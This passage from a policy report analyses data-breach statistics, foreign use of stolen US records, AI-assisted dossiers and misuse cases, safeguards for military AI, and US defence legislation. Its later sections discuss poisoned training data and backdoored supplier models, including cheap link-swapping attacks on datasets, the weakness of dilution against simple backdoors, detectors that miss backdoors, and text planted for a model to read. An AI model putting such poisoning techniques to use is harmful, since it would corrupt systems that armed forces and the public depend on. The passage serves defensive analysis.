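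Newer counts have risen much faster. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsored, found that publicly known security incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. It estimates that a typical organisation's yearly chance of an incident rose from 2.5 to 9.3 percent. The latest figure for public bodies is 10.9 percent. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) counts 79 percent more US data compromises than five years earlier.

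Part of this increase comes from disclosure laws and from ransomware, which attackers usually use to make money. Cyentia attributes the public sector's high rate to stricter reporting rules, and finds that the risk to the very largest companies has fallen. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found that small breaches grew fastest in state records. Breaches affecting fewer than 250 people in Indiana grew by an average of 20 percent a quarter between 2016 and mid-2020, compared with 10 percent for those affecting 500 or more in California.

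Reported incidents have therefore become much more common, but it is less clear whether thefts like OPM's have too. The best evidence that they have is the growth in large hacks up to 2017. An estimate based on a constant rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

Poor reporting makes trends in insider theft especially hard to judge. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) counts 21 cases of insider wrongdoing in the first half of 2026, up from three in all of 2025, and attributes the increase to layoffs at technology companies and recruitment by foreign states. But only 24 percent of breach notices described how the attack happened. Some of the rest could have involved insiders, so the true totals for both years may be higher.

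### Why the average breach is misleading

Breach sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few breaches are so large that they dominate the total. The OPM theft involved 21.5 million background files and the FBI sample had 5,000 records, so their average, about 11 million, is far from the size of either.

Wheatley and colleagues describe the sizes of hacks with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a breach exceeds x records is

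Pr(X > x) = (x/u)^−α

where u is the smallest size considered and α sets how quickly large breaches become rare. They estimated that α fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. At 0.35, 45 percent of the hacks that exceed a million records would also exceed ten million. At 0.65, only 22 percent would. When α is below 1, the formula has no finite average at all, so the average in real data keeps jumping as larger breaches arrive.

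In practice, the size of a breach must have a maximum, because nobody can steal more records than exist. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) estimated this maximum at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half within five years. In December 2016, Yahoo reported a breach that affected three billion accounts, at least ten times the estimated maximum.

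Edwards and colleagues preferred a log-normal distribution, which also allows for very large breaches but has a finite average. The 2019 study found that a log-normal distribution and a Pareto distribution with a maximum fitted recent hacks about equally well. The choice matters little to an agency planning for a theft, because the average is a poor guide under either. Among US government breaches of more than 10,000 records, half exposed 72,000 or fewer, while the largest exposed 76 million.

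Yearly totals are just as unstable. The number of US compromises rose by 5 percent in 2025, but the number of victims fell from 1.4 billion to 279 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breaches Hit Record High but Victim Numbers Decline*. In the first half of 2026, organisations issued about 471 million notices, and 58 percent of them came from a single breach of the education platform Canvas.

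Insurance data show a similar pattern when size is measured in organisations instead of people. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used more than 5,000 claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify over 150 events that each hit several organisations. An event ten times larger was five to seven times less likely. They expect an event 100 times larger than the biggest in their data about once every 206 years. That is a large extrapolation from five years of claims, and they say only that the pattern is statistically plausible.

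The maximum size of a breach of federal staff records depends on how many files one system holds. An agency therefore learns more about its risk by asking what would happen if someone copied its whole database than by multiplying the rate of breaches by their average size.

### Whether spies use what they steal

Former officials have said that stolen data helped expose American intelligence staff. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* cites three who said that, around 2013, Chinese intelligence began identifying undercover CIA officers soon after they landed in African and European countries, sometimes as soon as they cleared passport control. The intruder at the Office of Personnel Management did not copy its background files until mid-2014, so if the officials remembered the date correctly, China must first have used other data.

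Truthdig's *China and Russia Are Cross-Indexing Hacked Data to Identify U.S. Spies*, which reproduces a Los Angeles Times report, cites officials who said both countries were combining clearance applications with airline records and medical insurance forms. The officials said at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who helped undercover officers abroad had been compromised.

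These accounts make it likely that p is above zero, but they come from unnamed or former officials and don't give the number of people in the files who came to harm. An average would also be misleading here, because most of the 21.5 million people in OPM's background files are of little interest to a spy, while an undercover officer could face a high risk.

The harm, h, is equally hard to estimate. Studies of breach costs don't help much because their figures mainly reflect what companies spend or lose, not harms such as the arrest of an informant. Wheatley and colleagues, for example, cite press figures of $1 to $5 per record for the largest breaches. Even when people have died, as in the dispute over the Afghan list, investigators may be unable to say which deaths a leak caused.

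These terms are much more uncertain than the breach rate. The 95 percent range for the rate spans a factor of 30, whereas the OPM theft was about 4,300 times as large as the FBI sample. The estimated chance of use could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Even a precise figure for λ would leave the overall estimate very rough.

### What AI changes

AI makes it faster to search through stolen records, which should raise p. If 200 analysts each read one OPM background file a day for 250 days a year, they would need 430 years to read all 21.5 million. If 1,000 copies of a program each read one file a minute, they would finish in 15 days. An ordinary database search could already find people with overdue loans, so AI adds most where the useful facts are in interview notes or scattered across several databases.

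Chinese services have wanted such tools for years. According to a New York Times report based on internal memos and carried by The Japan Times (2023), Chinese spies asked contractors for AI that would create "instant dossiers" on people of interest in Beijing's embassy district. The program would have drawn on cameras, number plates, phone data and contacts. This is evidence of demand for automated dossiers, but the spies proposed using surveillance data from China, not records stolen from the US.

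The evidence that China has applied AI to stolen American records is less direct. US agencies suspect China of using AI to sift data from Marriott, Equifax, the insurer Anthem and the US government's personnel files, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Asia Financial. A Microsoft executive said China already appeared to be doing something similar, and Beijing denied it.

Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company, list dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress, The Record reports. GoLaxy denied the findings of the researchers who published the papers and said its products mainly use open-source data, according to Defense One (2025). The company had removed references to its work with Beijing from its website, which makes the denial less convincing, though a company can compile dossiers on politicians without stolen data.

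The most detailed public evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, an Iran-linked user compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces. The user drew on ship and aircraft transponder data, websites that revealed naval movements, and photo captions that named American personnel. These sources were all public, so the case shows that AI can help an adversary find targets without a breach. Anthropic reports no attack based on the handbooks.

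Two Chinese cases resemble what an intelligence service could do with clearance files. In one, a religious affairs unit used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month from a single office, work that had once needed many teams of analysts. Its templates had a space for recording leverage over each person. In the other, an operator who spoke no Arabic was trying to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. The operator used Claude to identify people with money problems or relatives in Xinjiang and to write to them in the local dialect. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Faster searching would help a service less if it had too few officers to approach the people it found, and in the recruitment case AI did part of that work.

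In the clearest example of AI applied to stolen material, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also combined hotel guest records with data from guests' devices to choose further targets, particularly Ukrainian officials and drone makers.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can see only what its own customers do. A state that runs its own model would not appear in such a report. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and writes dossiers on their users. It runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

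AI may also raise λ. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an AI-orchestrated operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025. By 2026 the company had found that every kind of attacker it investigated used AI this way. In one intrusion, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Such attacks also increase clustering, because a single break-in causes many breaches at once. Defenders can use AI too, so nobody can yet say how far the rate will change, but a rate based on the years since 2013 mostly reflects attacks by people who didn't have these tools.

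### Why thefts reveal little about sabotage

No such calculation is possible for poisoned or backdoored models in targeting systems, because there are no public cases to count. The absence of cases limits how high the rate could be only if every case would have become public. In that case, if sabotage had occurred 0.3 times a year since Project Maven began in 2017, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing none in ten years, so a higher rate would seem unlikely. But if only one case in ten became public, the true rate could be as high as three a year.

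Theft statistics can't show how often tampering occurs, because thefts are much more likely to become public. A developer whose training data has been corrupted, for example, may have no customers to notify.

Theft provides some information about access, which many kinds of sabotage also require. The rate of sabotage by intruders is the rate of intrusions, multiplied by the share of intruders who can change data and by the share of those who choose to. Past breaches help estimate the rate of intrusions. They provide little evidence about how many intruders can change data, since OPM's logs were too poor to show whether its intruder had altered anything. Intruders would probably be more willing to change data at the start of a war and, if Bresnick and Probasco are right, as armed forces come to rely more on AI.

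Poisoned web text and backdoored models from suppliers don't require an intrusion, so neither would appear in breach statistics. This kind of sabotage could therefore increase even in years when thefts declined.

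## Safeguards and the failures they address

Agencies have to choose safeguards without knowing how often theft or sabotage will happen, and a measure that works against one may do nothing about the other. Encryption, for example, can make a stolen file unreadable, but it does not stop someone from entering a false record.

### Protecting stored dossiers

An agency can reduce what can be stolen or leaked by holding and sharing less data. The British official who leaked the Afghan list meant to share 150 names, and copying only those rows into a new file would have protected everyone else. OPM could have deleted its old background files or moved them offline. An agency that uses AI will find deletion harder to accept, because software might one day find something useful in almost any old record.

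Developers who need data only to train or test a model can sometimes use masked copies, which replace real details with realistic false ones. The NSA and its partners recommend this in their 2025 guidance on AI data. Masking doesn't work for the dossier, since an investigator needs the person's real name and debts.

An agency can also split its files among separate databases. Suppose one database holds 20 million files, and thieves have a 5 percent chance of copying it each year. If the agency splits it into ten equal databases that each carry the same risk, the chance of at least one theft in a year rises to 40 percent. The average loss is still a million files a year, but a single theft now exposes two million files instead of 20 million. This benefit disappears if one administrator's password opens all ten. Splitting also makes it harder to combine data, which is the purpose of a targeting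 or surveillance system.

Encryption works best against someone who steals a disk or intercepts a transfer. It does less against an intruder with a valid account, because the system decrypts files for its users. The second OPM intruder had elevated access, so encrypting the background files might not have stopped the theft. Two-factor login would have been a better obstacle, and good logs would have helped OPM notice the copying.

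The House Oversight Committee's majority made 13 recommendations after the breach. According to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*, they included replacing old systems, relying less on Social Security numbers and giving agencies' chief information officers more authority. The majority also recommended "zero trust", a design in which a network checks every user and device at each request, even those already inside. These checks could have made it harder for the intruder to get from the contractor's account to the background files.

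A congressional report can't compel agencies to follow its recommendations. OPM said in 2016 that it had introduced two-factor login, which dealt with one of the worst weaknesses. Progress across the government looks poor, since 13 of the 24 major agencies still acknowledged significant flaws in their security controls a decade later.

### Limiting what insiders can do

Limiting each user to the data their job requires would have reduced the harm Jack Teixeira could do, because a network technician didn't need to read assessments of the war in Ukraine. The same limit would do less to stop a corrupt detective, whose job requires looking up strangers. It can also hinder intelligence work, because an analyst who can see only files about one country may miss a link to another.

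Reviewing searches is more useful against the detective, but automated alarms produce too many false positives. Auditors can instead check searches at random. Suppose they check 1 percent of searches against the case files and recognise a false reason half the time. A detective who sells two searches per shift would have an 18 percent chance of being caught after 20 shifts and a 92 percent chance after 250. A force that makes 200,000 searches a day would need 2,000 checks a day, which would occupy about 42 full-time auditors at ten minutes per check. Random audits would therefore work reasonably well against a regular seller, but poorly against someone who sells a single important record.

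Requiring two people to approve an action makes it harder for an insider to cause harm alone, but it takes time. At Maven's highest reported rate, 20 reviewers would have about six minutes for each target. If every target needed two separate checks, each check would get less than three minutes. An agency could instead reserve the rule for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as exporting a whole database or removing a building from the no-strike list.

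A second person checking the file might not have stopped the Afghan leak, because the extra rows were hidden. A program that counted the rows in every outgoing file would have been more reliable and wouldn't have slowed anyone down much.

### Why a signature doesn't prove that a record is true

The 2025 guidance recommends giving data a hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. Whoever creates or revises the data also signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A ledger stores each change as a new entry, and users can't edit old entries.

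If the Defense Intelligence Agency had signed its incorrect entry for the school in Minab, the signature would still have been valid, because the agency was the source. Yemen's government could likewise have signed its incomplete tip in 2010. The NSA and its partners acknowledge this limit, warning that signed labels on media files don't by themselves establish whether the content is "true". An intruder who controls an analyst's account may also be able to sign a false record with the analyst's key.

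The ledger would be most useful after someone discovered an intrusion. Officers could look up every entry that the compromised account had touched instead of rechecking the whole target list. It could also show that nobody had revised an entry for ten years, but at Minab commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence.

Checking whether a record is true requires a source that doesn't depend on it. Suppose two sources are each wrong about 5 percent of buildings. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same building once in 400 cases, but if the second source copied the first, this will happen once in 20. At Minab the independent evidence existed, so the missing safeguard was a rule to halt a strike when sources conflict until someone resolves the conflict. Commanders may resist such a rule because it would also delay strikes on genuine targets whenever a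 source was mistaken.

### Testing models and working without them

The guidance recommends repeated testing, because new data or user feedback can change a model after it passes its first test. It also advises developers to check that training material hasn't changed since it was approved. This check matters for collections of links to other people's websites, because an attacker can poison the collection by changing what the links lead to. For some of these collections, an effective attack costs about $1,000, or $60 in one case. Comparing a file's hash with the original's reveals the change, but this doesn't work for a web page that a developer collects for the first time, because there is no earlier version to compare.

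Other parts of the guidance are weaker against backdoors. It suggests that a gradual loss of accuracy usually means the world has changed and a sudden loss more likely means an attack, but a backdoored model may show neither. It also suggests adding clean training data to dilute a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' experiment, published five months later, casts doubt on this advice for simple backdoors, though dilution probably still helps against general damage.

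Detectors miss some backdoors, so a buyer can also compare models from different suppliers and investigate where their outputs differ. This requires staff who understand the models. Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* argues that such outsourcing discourages the military from developing the expertise to understand and reduce the system's risks.

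Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence reliably prevents poisoning, and recommends exercises that test how analysts behave when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable. An armed force also needs a way to keep working after it stops trusting a system. It could replace a faulty model with an earlier version, but a corrupted target database might require a return to manual work, which staff would need to remember how to do. Judging by the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the same staff working by hand might manage only about 1 percent as much.

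### What US rules require

CISA's 2025 guidance on securing AI data is advisory. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the agency "encouraged" federal bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance draws on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its catalogue of security controls. Such documents generally become binding only when a law, policy or contract requires compliance.

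The US defence authorisation act for 2026 (NDAA), which became law in December 2025, imposes duties mostly on the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt and implement an AI security policy. The policy must address model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing and monitoring. The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by August 31 on the gaps in its protections.

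The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for AI systems that the Pentagon acquires, including their training data and model weights. The framework must cover insiders, poisoning, tampering and theft, and draw on NIST's publications where feasible. The section sets a deadline for a progress update but not for the framework itself. Contractors will have to comply only after the Pentagon changes its procurement rules or takes similar action.

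Congress wanted the Pentagon to build this framework on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which covers contractors' security. But on July 13 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, due to start in November, and began reviewing the scheme's burden on companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The review is also supposed to preserve security, so the suspension may only be a delay.

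The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) establishes a team to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the team's assessment standards aren't due until June 2027, and that "major" means at least 500 users a year. Maven easily meets that threshold, but a secret targeting tool with 50 users would not, even if its mistakes could be just as deadly.

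### Evidence of compliance

No public evidence appears to show that the Pentagon has issued the security policy or delivered the August report, but both may exist because the act doesn't require it to publish either. Similarly, Basumallik and colleagues found that at the end of June, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set up a committee on advanced AI that was due by April 1.

The Pentagon's stated priorities give some reason to doubt how fully it will apply safeguards. Section 1513 requires the department to weigh security against the cost of slowing AI development. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing. The center also criticises a 2024 White House memorandum on AI in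 national security for letting agencies waive safeguards that would seriously impede critical operations. A false record or a compromised model could do the most harm in those operations.

### Proposals for 2027

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and would protect people who report in good faith from retaliation. After the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fix was in place before it kept using the system. The programme could help an analyst who noticed strange output from a targeting model. It might not cover an old entry in a database, because the draft defines an incident by what an AI system does.

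The same draft sets a goal of deploying new AI systems within 30 days of their public release, after security tests and supply-chain checks. Faster deployment would help the Pentagon replace a model it no longer trusted. But a month is probably too short to search a large model thoroughly for hidden behaviour, because some detection methods need so much computing power.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed security standards for AI agents and a central store of incident reports. It also wanted the Pentagon to assess whether AI is eroding essential military skills, which would make it harder for staff to fall back on manual work. In October, a separate bipartisan bill proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

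The House committee released the final version of the annual defence bill on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a trial of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems, but the trial would not require the whole department to use them.

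### Which safeguards would have helped

The table gives a judgment about whether each safeguard would have prevented or greatly reduced the harm. "Probably" assumes that people used the safeguard properly. The last two rows concern experiments because there are no public cases in targeting systems.

| Case | Holding less data | Strong login | Logs and search reviews | Limited access or second approval | Signed change records | Independent sources | Model tests |
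|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM theft | Probably | Probably | Probably | Might | No | No | No |
| Afghan spreadsheet | Probably | No | Might | Might | No | No | No |
| Salt Typhoon | Might | Might | Probably | Might | No | No | No |
| Mexico City and Tehran cameras | Might | Might | Might | Might | No | No | No |
| 2026 FBI and CIA breaches | Might | Might | Might | Might | No | No | No |
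| Paid searches in China and Russia | Might | No | Might | Might | No | No | No |
| Teixeira leak | No | No | Probably | Probably | No | No | No |
| Yemen strike | No | No | No | No | No | Might | No |
| Minab strike | Might | No | No | No | Might | Probably | No |
| Backdoored model from a supplier | No | No | No | No | No | Might | Might |
| Text planted for a model to read | No | No | Might | Might | No | Might | Might |

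Many of the "might" entries reflect missing information. For example, nobody has published how the intruders got into the FBI's police database, so it isn't clear whether a stronger login would have stopped them. "Independent sources" means a second supplier's model when the model is backdoored, and the original document when text has been planted. For planted text, "limited access" means restricting what the model itself can reach or do.

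Signed change records do poorly in the table, despite their prominence in the 2025 guidance, because the public cases are mostly thefts and honest mistakes, which signatures do little to prevent. Signing would become much more valuable if intruders started to alter records. An agency can't reconstruct a reliable history afterward, so it would have to start keeping one before it had a known case to justify the expense.

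### The case for not collecting some data

Some data collections may be impossible to protect for as long as they remain useful to a spy. If thieves had a 2 percent chance of copying a database each year, the chance of at least one theft over 40 years would be about 55 percent. An agency could reduce the annual risk, but it would have to keep it low through decades of new staff, new software and changing budgets. On this view, an agency should create such a collection only if it would still be worth having after an enemy got a copy.

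Bulk data that the military buys from commercial brokers is a good candidate for this test because it covers many people whom nobody suspects of anything. The Brennan Center wants Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data about Americans without legal process. The Center argues for the bill on grounds of privacy and court oversight, but buying less data would also reduce the amount that could be stolen or leaked from the government.

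One objection to holding less data is that agencies need many of these records to do their jobs. Police can't look for a wanted person without a list of warrants, and a government that stopped investigating applicants for classified work would make it easier for foreign agents to get hired. If an agency refuses to buy commercial data, the broker still has a copy that a foreign intelligence service could buy or steal. But the government's copy may be more dangerous if analysts have linked it to secret records or marked the people who interest them.

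The reply is convincing for warrants and clearance checks, but it doesn't show that an agency needs to keep every record permanently or online. An agency might keep the result of a clearance investigation and delete a neighbour's remarks about the applicant's drinking. Investigators would lose some context at the next review and might have to interview the neighbour again. The reply is much weaker for data that an agency gathers only because it might be useful someday, since the agency can't yet name a benefit to weigh against the harm of a theft.
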